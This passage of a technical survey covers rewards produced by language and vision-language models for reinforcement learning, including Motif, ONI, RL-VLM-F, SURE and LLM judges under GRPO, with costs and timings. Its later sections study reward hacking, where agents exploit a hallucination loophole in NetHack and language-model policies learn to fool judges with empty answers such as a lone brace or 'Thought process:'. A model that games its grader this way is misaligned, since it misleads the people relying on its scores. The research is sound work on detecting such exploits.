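Storing answers also makes mistakes permanent. If the model wrongly labels a caption as helpful and the system stores that label, the agent is rewarded every time the caption appears and can learn to seek it out. Querying the model again at every step lets random errors average out.

### Learning from a fixed set of labels

A table has nothing to offer for a caption it doesn't contain. A learned reward model, a small network trained to reproduce the large model's labels, can at least make a guess. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained such a network for NetHack in three stages:

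1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of game messages and picks the one that is the better sign of progress, or neither.
2. A small network learns to give each message a reward r that agrees with these choices.
3. An agent trains on the network's rewards, either alone or added to the game's own reward. Nobody queries Llama 2 any more.

The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry model, as R* does, to calculate the probability that message a is better than message b:

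P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The loss for a pair is −log P(a ≻ b) if Llama 2 chose a, −log P(b ≻ a) if it chose b, and the average of the two if it chose neither. Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a reward of 2 and "That door is closed." a reward of 0. The probability that the first message is better is then 0.88. If Llama 2 chose the first message, the loss is 0.13. If it chose the second, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two rewards towards each other. If it chose neither, the loss is lowest when the rewards are equal.

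Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the rewards in two ways before training the agent. They set rewards below a threshold to zero, because small differences between messages are mostly noise. They also divided each reward by a power of the number of times its message had appeared so far in the episode. Zheng and colleagues later used the same adjustment with the third power, so the second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh. The total reward for repeating an event within an episode therefore never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward. This prevents loops in which an agent walks in circles to collect the same bonus, and limits the damage from a permanently wrong label.

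An agent trained only on Motif's rewards achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards raised the score further. On the sparse-reward tasks of reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, Motif made clear progress, while agents with only the game's reward, or with an added bonus for novelty, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with the novelty bonus eventually did best. Changing a sentence in the prompt changed the agents' behaviour. They collected 106% more gold when the prompt favoured gold, and killed 150% more monsters when it favoured combat. A prompt favouring descent had less effect, with 17% more descents.

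The weak point is the collection of messages, which came from agents that Klissarov and colleagues had already trained for a billion steps to maximise the game score. They recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps in each of ten training runs, which gave them a mixture of clumsy and competent play. Zheng and colleagues point out that this assumes a dense reward that an agent can already learn from, which many tasks lack. Klissarov and colleagues also left the reward network unchanged while the new agent trained. If that agent discovered something absent from the recordings, the network could estimate its value only from the wording of similar messages.

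### How Motif's agents found the Oracle

The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's rewards added to the game's own, agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes, although they almost never went past the first level.

Instead, the agents survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mould, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle, which the environment counted as success.

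The loophole was in the environment's test for success, not in Llama 2's preferences. Agents trained only on the game's reward never found it. Motif's rewards taught agents to stay alive and fight, and those skills let them exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because rewards that each led to reasonable behaviour on their own did not do so when combined. When they reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Motif also worked, though less often, when success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating.

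A small change in wording altered some of the preferences, which altered the learned reward, and after long training the agents behaved completely differently. This would have been hard to predict from the accuracy of the labels.

### Comparing images

Motif needs captions, which NetHack already supplies. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images and spreads the labelling over all of training. Every few thousand steps, the system draws random pairs of images from the agent's experience. A VLM describes both images and compares them with the goal, and a second query turns this text into a preference. The system discards pairs for which the VLM reports no clear difference.

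After each round of labels, the reward network trains further and the system recalculates the reward of every stored step. The training algorithm learns from old experience as well as new, so without this recalculation the policy would keep learning from outdated rewards.

For three tasks with a simulated robot arm, the system labelled 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 pairs. This averages one label per 100 steps, and each label takes two queries.

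Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. Their method did better than CLIP similarity scores on all seven. On every task except folding a cloth, it also matched or beat a version that took its preferences from the benchmark's own reward. They made the robot-arm tasks easier for the VLM by rendering the robot transparent, which would take extra image processing in a real laboratory. They also started the gripper close to the object.

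Another baseline trained a network on scores from 0 to 1 that the same VLM gave to single images. It did worse on every task. On the drawer task, the VLM probably gave nearly every image a 0, and the network learned to predict 0 for every image. Comparing images avoids this problem because one failed attempt can still be better than another.

However, this evidence is not enough to dismiss VLM-based ratings. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that absolute ratings make better use of a VLM's feedback than comparisons do. The problem with ratings may therefore be partly how a network learns from them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps the comparisons but gets each label from a single query.

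The VLM mislabelled pairs of images or reported no difference more often when the two images showed similar amounts of progress. This matters late in training, when a policy can improve only if the reward distinguishes a nearly finished attempt from a finished one.

If recordings of the task already exist, all the labelling can happen before training. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a VLM score every recorded action from 0 to 10, so the number of scores grows with the size of the dataset. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) instead labels a sample of image pairs and trains a reward network on them. In both cases, the policy learns only from the recordings, so the rewards cannot become outdated as the policy changes, but the recordings limit what it can learn.

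### Labelling in the background

Zheng and colleagues wanted to do without Motif's collection of messages. ONI, the system behind their two-billion-step runs, labels what the agent encounters in the background while the policy trains. With the simplest of ONI's rewards, the arrangement looks roughly like this:

```python
labels = {}       # caption -> 1 (helpful) or 0 (unhelpful)
waiting = []      # captions without a label, newest at the end

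def reward(caption):                  # runs at every step
    if caption in labels:
        return labels[caption]
    if caption not in waiting:
        waiting.append(caption)
    return 0                          # no label yet, no reward

def label_in_background():            # runs alongside training
    while True:
        if waiting:
            caption = waiting.pop()   # last in, first out
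            labels[caption] = ask_model(caption)
```

The order of the queue matters because captions can arrive faster than the model can label them. If the model labelled the oldest caption first, it would fall further behind and end up labelling things the agent did hours ago. Labelling the newest first keeps the labels close to what the current policy does, but some older captions may never get one.

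A caption without a label earns nothing. This is the safer default, since small undeserved rewards tend to do more harm than missing ones.

ONI can calculate the reward in three ways. Retrieval is the table lookup above. Classification trains a small network on the same labels, and the network can also classify captions that have no label. Ranking has the language model compare pairs of captions and fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, as Motif does, so the reward can distinguish a slightly good event from a very good one.

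The background labelling slowed training only a little. Zheng and colleagues report that ONI kept about 80% to 95% of the original throughput. It ran at 30,000 steps per second without a reward network and 26,000 with the classifier.

ONI with classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. The Oracle result is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept the version of the task that counts hallucinations as success. Retrieval was usually only slightly worse than classification, probably because the same messages keep coming up early in the game. Ranking brought no clear benefit.

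These tasks are not a demanding test of the labels, though, because the simple baseline that adds up stored numbers for each word did about as well on most of them. The baseline failed completely on three tasks when the researchers stopped dividing the reward by how often a caption had appeared. The language model had a clear advantage only with the two opposite goals, gold and combat. The baseline had confused these goals, whereas ONI's agents behaved differently under each.

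Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Using four labelling GPUs instead of one produced more labels but did not noticeably improve the agents. With only 1% of the labels, performance collapsed with retrieval but stayed about the same with classification. Retrieval looks up labels in a table, so it loses the reward for every caption whose label is missing, whereas a classification network can predict missing labels once it has enough examples to learn the pattern.

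Removing duplicate captions was a bad way to save labels, as the ranking version failed to learn without them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this was because the blank message, by far the most common, then counted as only one caption among 70,000 and hardly ever appeared in a comparison. The network may therefore have learned a poor reward for what the agent saw most of the time.

### Choosing what to label

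If most labels are redundant, a system that chooses them well should need fewer. The usual approach is to label whatever the reward network is least certain about, but this can waste labels on situations that no good policy would enter.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose which states to label, given recorded data and a fixed number of labels. They found no simple rule that worked everywhere. In a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling half the states at random gave a return of 0.7 out of 1, while favouring the most visited states gave 0.2, because the recordings rarely passed through the doorway. On a path along a cliff, favouring the most visited states did better, with a return of −166 compared with −1,236 for random choice.

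The researchers then found that many states in the best selections lay on the most rewarding paths, or close enough to help an agent that had strayed from one. Traps and other penalties were also worth labelling early so that the policy would learn to avoid them. In their experiments, they set every unlabelled reward to zero or to the lowest possible value and did not train a reward network.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, added such a network. Their method, SURE, gives each candidate the score

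ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

where σ is the network's uncertainty about the reward. The factor ρ is large if the current policy is likely to get from this state to the ones that look most valuable so far. A state with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01 scores 0.005, while one with σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2 scores 0.008. SURE would therefore label the second state first, although the network is much less uncertain about it.

The table shows the share of recorded states that needed labels for the trained policy to reach 95% of the return it achieved with every state labelled.

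| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Reachability alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Two-legged running | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, selecting by uncertainty alone was barely better than selecting at random. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Learn More with Less* that classic uncertainty-based selection did not beat random selection when they trained language models on mathematics.

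Whether SURE's saving is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. The large maze has about 4 million recorded steps, so SURE needs roughly 6,000 labels and random selection needs 115,000. At $0.0001 per label, the price of a short text query to Haiku 5.5, SURE's labels cost $0.60 and the random ones cost $11.50. But SURE refits the reward network and retrains the policy to pick each new label, which would easily cost more than the $11 it saves. Careful selection makes more sense when labels come from people or an expensive model.

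Both of these selection experiments used true rewards as labels. When a VLM provides the labels, the most informative pairs for the reward network may be the ones the VLM can't tell apart. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs that are both informative and easy to distinguish, so that the VLM declines to answer less often. The system reached an average success rate of 88.9% on robot manipulation tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines. Some of this gain may come from rewards that the VLM constructs, which the policy follows early in training before the learned preferences take over.

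A system can also query the VLM at most once per episode. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a small network trained on expert videos picks the most promising image from each episode. If no image is promising enough, the VLM is not queried and the episode gets no success reward. Otherwise, the VLM judges whether the task succeeded. With episodes of 500 steps, this means at most 2,000 queries per million steps. A separate exploration reward guides the agent between queries. The small network may filter out a success that looks unlike the expert videos.

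*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) also gives rewards only at the end of an episode. In its experiments, every episode ran to the full time limit, because stopping on success would have signalled success to the agent regardless of the VLM's output.

### Replacing queries with programs

If a model writes the reward as a program, the agent can train without querying the model. Eureka's reward code reads the simulator's variables, but a VLM can also write a program that reads images. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 one image of the starting position and one of the finished task. GPT-4 identified the task, split it into subtasks and wrote scripts that find the relevant objects and check whether each subtask is complete.

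In a grid world with a key and a door, the script looked for a yellow shape with more than four corners and counted the key as collected once that shape disappeared. It recognised an open door by its change from a near-square to a narrow rectangle. Such rules take almost no time to run, but they are only as reliable as their visual cues. For example, the script would also count the key as collected if something hid it.

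Venuto and colleagues tested the scripts on two recordings of an expert and 100 recordings of random behaviour. The scripts had to detect the completion of each subtask in the expert's recordings but almost never in the random ones, and GPT-4 rewrote any that failed. Across five sets of tasks, GPT-4 failed 59 times while producing 20 working scripts. Eleven of those failures came from trying to recognise a blue object shaped like an M.

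A similar check in BIRD rejected none of roughly 600 reward programs, probably because BIRD's programs could read an object's position directly, while these scripts had to find the object first. BIRD also used a much newer model. Neither check tests many near misses, since an expert rarely produces them and random behaviour rarely gets that close.

Agents trained with the scripts' rewards solved the larger key-and-door grid, while agents trained with only the sparse reward could not. The scripts' rewards also helped a simulated arm succeed more often at pushing and sliding a block. For three more complicated robot tasks, the researchers trained no policies and checked only whether the scripts gave higher rewards to better policies, which the scripts generally did.

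The scripts identified objects mainly by colour and shape, so shadows, overlapping objects and similar colours caused errors. A person also had to combine the scripts into a single reward function. *Representation-Guided Generation and Integration of Executable Programs for Robot Manipulation* (2026) applies the same approach to planning. A model writes programs that interpret a scene and compute a plan, and these programs can be reused for new starting positions and goals of the same kind without querying the model again.

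### Outdated rewards and copied errors

The methods differ in when their rewards stop fitting the situation and in how much work they need beforehand.

| Method | When rewards go out of date | Unfamiliar situations | Work before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels (Motif) | The policy moves beyond the recordings | The network guesses | Collect recordings, label them, train a network |
| Background labels (ONI) | Labelling falls behind the policy | Zero or a guess until a label arrives | Set up a second machine for the model |
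| Selected labels (SURE) | The estimate of which states matter is wrong | The network guesses | Collect recordings; retrain repeatedly while labelling |
| Program (Code as Reward) | The appearance of the scene changes | The same rule applies, right or wrong | Find example recordings, check and assemble scripts |

When an agent finds a weakness in the reward network, background labelling can help fix it. The agent's new behaviour produces new captions or images, the large model labels some of them, and training on those labels can correct the network. With fixed labels, the weakness remains for the rest of training. But more labels can't correct a mistake that the large model makes every time.

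The large models make many mistakes. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several VLMs on 100 image pairs per task, where guessing would be right half the time. The best all-round model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Some smaller models scored very well on single tasks, such as 90% on milking a cow in Minecraft, but were less reliable overall.

An accuracy of 70% can be enough if the errors are random. Suppose a VLM compares many pairs of the same kind and picks the better image in 70% of them. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the better image's reward exceeds the other's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Perfect labels would give a larger gap but the same order. If the VLM always misjudges one kind of image, the reward network learns the wrong order for it, and training pushes the policy towards the worse outcome.

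A larger model does not always help. Klissarov and colleagues found that the success rate on one NetHack task rose as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when Zheng and colleagues repeated Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters did about equally well on two tasks, apparently because the small model had become good enough at judging short game messages.

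*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the learned reward as a potential, which limits the harm from errors copied from the vision language model (VLM), provided the task already has a correct reward, even a sparse one. When the VLM is the only source of reward, the training process has no way to distinguish the VLM's mistakes from its good judgements.

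## When the agent being trained is itself a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to answer medical questions or operate a computer. Here the language model is the policy, and a rollout is one full response or one attempt at a longer task. A program can often check the answer to a maths problem, but good medical advice has no single correct wording. For tasks like this, a second language model, called the LLM judge, grades each response, and the grade becomes the reward.

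Querying a model for every reward is far more practical when the policy is itself a language model, because such a policy is slow. Zheng and colleagues' NetHack system ran at 32,000 steps per second. In a medical training run in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), a machine with eight A100 GPUs took 460 seconds to write 256 responses, or 1.8 seconds each. One labelling GPU in the NetHack experiments produced 11.5 labels per second. At that rate, a judge could grade each response 20 times in the 1.8 seconds it took to write. The real number would be lower, since a medical answer is much longer than a game message.

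### Comparing responses within a group

Every experiment below uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, the judge scores them, and response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six out of eight, each of the six has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal. If the judge overrates every response by the same amount, the error does no harm because subtracting the group average removes it.

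### How many calls a run makes

The number of judge calls in one training step, meaning one round of responses and the update that follows, is

prompts × responses per prompt × criteria × scored turns

The criteria come from a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain or avoid. In the medical run, each training step used 32 prompts with eight responses each. GPT-5.5 judged each response once, at the end, making a separate call to answer a yes-or-no question for each of about 30 criteria. That gives 32 × 8 × 30 = 7,680 calls per step, close to the measured average of 7,716. The policy did best in validation after 120 steps, or about 926,000 calls. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating would need only 256 calls per step, but it would have to weigh 30 criteria at once.

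A judge call in the medical run averaged 1,137 input tokens and 6 output tokens. Making 100,000 such calls would cost about $12 at Claude Haiku 5.5's prices and about $930 at Claude Fable 5.2's. If the judge reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, the totals would be about $62 and $4,900. Without reasoning, all 926,000 calls would cost $108 at Haiku's prices or $8,600 at Fable's, compared with about $600 for the GPUs at an assumed $1 per hour. Judging can therefore be a minor expense or the main one, depending on the model used.

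### Where the time goes

A typical training step in the medical run took 2,274 seconds. Judging took 1,451 of these, generating the responses 460, and updating the policy 107. The judge, GPT-5.5, ran on its provider's hardware, so the eight training GPUs were probably mostly idle during judging. At $1 per GPU-hour, that idle time costs $3.20 per training step, more than the $0.90 that the calls would cost with Haiku 5.5.

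Much of the wait came from a setting that limited the system to eight judge calls at a time. The total wait implies that each call took about 1.5 seconds. At the same speed per call, judging would take about three minutes with 64 calls at a time, but the provider might not allow that many. In one training step that Yazdani and colleagues examined, rate limits blocked 739 attempts.

Scoring responses with a language model can take much less time than generating them. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Scoring took 7% of each training step, while generating the responses took 71%.

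*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot et al., 2025) compares two rewards for training. In one, a 72-billion-parameter judge model checked how much of a reference answer each response covered and whether the response contradicted it. The other was the similarity between the embeddings of the response and the reference answer. Training took 264 GPU-hours (about $216) with the judge and 104 (about $85) with the embeddings. The run with the judge lasted only 27% longer (132 hours instead of 104), so most of the extra cost came from reserving a second GPU for the judge.

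The scores below average the accuracy of the citations, the coverage of the reference answer and the consistency with it.

| Test questions | Base model | Before training | Similarity reward | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial law | Qwen2.5 | 0.614 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| Commercial law | Typhoon2 | 0.591 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| Commercial law | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.603 | 0.760 | 0.753 |
| Tax rulings | Qwen2.5 | 0.373 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
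| Tax rulings | Typhoon2 | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.389 |
| Tax rulings | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.378 |

On commercial law, which the training questions also covered, the similarity reward did better than the judge with all three models. On the harder tax rulings, the judge did better with two of the three, but the margin was small compared with the variation between test runs. Similarity to the reference answer tracked answer quality on commercial law but had almost no relation to it on tax. It is a reasonable reward when a good answer resembles the reference, but a poor one when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

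### Judging earlier and sharing GPUs

A system can start judging before an attempt is over. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate computer programs by looking at screenshots and clicking. Their judge is a 9-billion-parameter model that plays four roles:

1. For each action, it describes what changed between the screenshots before and after.
2. It identifies what the agent clicked on, which together with the first description gives a text timeline of the attempt.
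3. It reads the timeline and, if something is unclear, picks a screenshot and asks a question about it.
4. It answers that question from the single screenshot. After at most eight rounds of questions, the third role scores the attempt.

The first two roles use no information from later in the attempt, so they run while the computer carries out the agent's next actions. This cut the overhead, mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction and made the whole round 17% shorter. The system still makes the same number of calls and, unlike ONI's background labelling, never leaves an attempt without a reward.

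Looking at one screenshot at a time also helps accuracy. When the researchers gave a different judge more and more screenshots of the same attempt, always including the decisive one, its F1 score fell from 68 to 61. F1 penalizes both missed successes and false alarms.

Agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 29.8% of test tasks, and agents trained on the benchmark's own rule-based checks on 26.5%, even though those same checks were used to measure success. SeekJudge was not fully independent of the rules, because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its final score on about 1,000 attempts labelled by them. In the one setting where the calibration came from other data, agents trained with SeekJudge still had the higher success rate, 36.5% compared with 30.4%.

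Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged only 22.6% utilisation because responses arrived in small batches. Their system, RollPacker, instead runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. Using an Nvidia GPU feature that lets two programs calculate at the same time made training steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing the GPUs without it.

Memory is the harder part, since the policy uses a lot of it while generating text. RollPacker keeps most of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU as they are needed. Overlapping the loading with the calculation made scoring up to 1.4 times as fast. RollPacker also scores each response as soon as it is complete, which made training 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast as it was when all responses were scored at the end. This training speedup was measured on a mixture of maths,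 code and judged questions, so it could be different for judged questions alone. Sharing might also have removed the need for the second GPU in the Thai study, but a 72-billion-parameter judge is much harder to fit next to a policy.

### Asking about fewer criteria

Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 80% of rubric criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. The usual rubric reward adds up points, so such a criterion adds the same amount to every response's reward, and this amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The judge calls for these criteria are wasted, but nobody can tell which calls those are until the judge has answered.

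The researchers' solution comes from the theory of exams. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The probability that a response of quality z meets the criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. A verdict is most informative when P is near one half. With a = 1, a criterion that half of the responses meet reveals about five times as much about quality as one that 98% meet. The system judges the most informative criterion first, updates its estimate of each response's quality, and picks the next.

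With half of the criteria, judging time fell from 1,457 to 735 seconds, and the whole training step became 24% shorter. Averaged over four datasets, the policies' scores stayed within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary training with every criterion. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered ordinary training's score by 2.3 points. Halving the criteria did lower the score of the researchers' own method, which beat ordinary training by 1.2 points when it used the full rubric. All of these figures come from a single training run per dataset.

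### Reading the policy's own activations

The internal values a language model computes as it writes carry some information about whether its latest step is correct. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) uses two very small classifiers to turn these values into a reward for agents that use tools over several turns. The first reads the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at the last token. It works well if the earlier steps were correct, but after a mistake it gives higher scores to steps that fit the mistake. In a test designed around such cases, classifiers of this kind ranked steps that continued an error above steps that repaired it. The second classifier corrects the score using statistics about attention, which show how much the model draws on different parts of the preceding text.

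PAIR takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a turn, compared with 500 for a call to GPT-4o-mini. A training run in these experiments needed up to 20,000 scores (four attempts of up to ten turns, over 500 training steps). Computing 20,000 scores would take four seconds with PAIR. With GPT-4o-mini it would take 2.8 hours making one call at a time, or about 42 minutes scoring the four attempts in parallel. PAIR also needs 1,600 labelled attempts before training, though fitting the classifiers to them takes 30 seconds.

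On two tool-use benchmarks, PAIR roughly matched the small judge while using almost no computation per score. Agents trained with PAIR succeeded in 24.9% and 45.0% of tasks, compared with 23.9% and 42.0% for agents trained with the judge and 18.5% and 38.8% for agents rewarded only for the final outcome. The first benchmark has just 53 scored test tasks, so PAIR's lead over the judge there is about half a task. PAIR's agents also received a bonus for turns that scored above the attempt's average so far. Without the bonus, they succeeded in about 23.0% and 41.5% of tasks, slightly below the judge.

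### Writing the checks as code

Reward code works for language models too. It suits requirements such as a word limit, a valid format or a citation that has to come from the supplied documents. Akarajaradwong and colleagues designed checks like these for their legal model. In simplified form, with each argument a set of law sections:

```python
def citation_reward(cited, provided, correct):
    if not cited or not cited <= provided:   # cites a law not in the prompt
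        return 0.0
    hits = len(cited & correct)
    return 2 * hits / (len(cited) + len(correct))
```

If a response cites three of the supplied sections, and two of those are among the four correct ones, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. A language model could write this scoring function in one call, and the function would work for every question in the dataset.

When the researchers trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 on the citation checks alone, its citation score rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but coverage of the reference answer fell from 0.556 to 0.548 and consistency fell from 0.823 to 0.804. Adding a reward for the answer itself raised all three scores, with the citation score reaching at least 0.70.

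The number of calls the code saves depends on how often each check is reused. The medical rubrics are specific to each prompt. If code could cover 10 of the 30 criteria, a language model would have to write 320 checks per training step to replace 2,560 judge calls. Over two passes through the data, each check would serve 16 responses. Yazdani and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Viswanathan and colleagues that generates a checklist for each prompt and combines a judge's scores with those of checking programs.

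Running code can also be slow. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, testing programs that the policy had written took 13% of each training step, nearly twice the judge's share. About 5% of prompts hit the 30-second limit. RollPacker therefore stops a test once it takes 1.5 times as long as the slowest correct solution so far, but never before two seconds.

Rules can also be wrong. On a benchmark of about 1,000 computer-use attempts, Wan and colleagues found 71 on which the rules and a GPT-5.5-based judge disagreed. A person who did not know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48 of them. Other rules go out of date, for example when a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one.

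### Which loopholes training finds

Some LLM judges accept responses that contain no answer at all, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether it is possible to predict which of these a policy will exploit. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. The researchers therefore calculated each pattern's exposure:

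exposure = N × p × FPR

A pattern's exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of responses per training step (256 here), p is how often the policy produces the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0. One that appears in only 0.5% of responses but that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so training should favor the first pattern.

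Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns on 471 maths problems. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced the patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. They recorded the exposures and then ran 36 training runs of 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward, while a hidden program checked whether the answers were correct.

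The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest starting frequency in only 2. A pattern with twice the exposure took over in about half as many training steps, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in these runs.

All 12 cases were on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO makes this likely because an accepted trick on a hard problem may be the only rewarded response in its group, which gives it an advantage of 2.5. On an easy problem, several correct answers are also rewarded, so the trick's advantage is smaller. In the earlier calculation, too, false positives did the most damage when real successes were rare.

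In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one of the patterns. The policy exploited another pattern each time, and exposure had predicted which one in three of the four runs. Blocking a known pattern is therefore not enough unless someone checks which pattern the policy exploits next. Exposure predicts only the first pattern to dominate. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

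Putting the patterns into the fine-tuning data made them far more common than they would normally be. In three control runs, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the same answers without the patterns, and it did not exploit the judge. This kind of audit also covers only the patterns someone has thought to test.

### Whether a costlier judge is harder to fool

A judge's size and accuracy are poor guides to whether policies will exploit it. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a judge with half a billion parameters accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A general-purpose judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a lone brace on 69% of problems, and policies exploited it. A 35-billion-parameter judge accepted essentially only one of the patterns. Two judges of equal size, one fine-tuned from the other, had accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% on ordinary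 tests. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one run.

Wan and colleagues compared three judges for computer-use agents. They tracked how much the success rate rose during training, both by each judge's scoring and by the rules.

| Judge | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
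| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

CUAJudge cost more per attempt than SeekJudge, yet most of the progress it reported was not real when measured by the rules. Errors in the rules may explain some of the gap between reported and measured progress. OS-Themis had the smallest gap, but it was so strict that the agents trained with it improved little.

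Policies also fooled frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in Schroeder and colleagues' robot experiments. Rewards that take almost no compute can be fooled too. With higher learning rates, PAIR's reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while success on the tasks dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues chose a learning rate low enough that the policy did not learn to fool the classifiers within 500 steps, but it might in a longer run.

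Collecting three verdicts per response instead of one triples the price of judging and helps mainly against random errors. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion, individual verdicts differed from the majority only 1.27% of the time. A response that tricks a judge this consistent once will probably trick it all three times.
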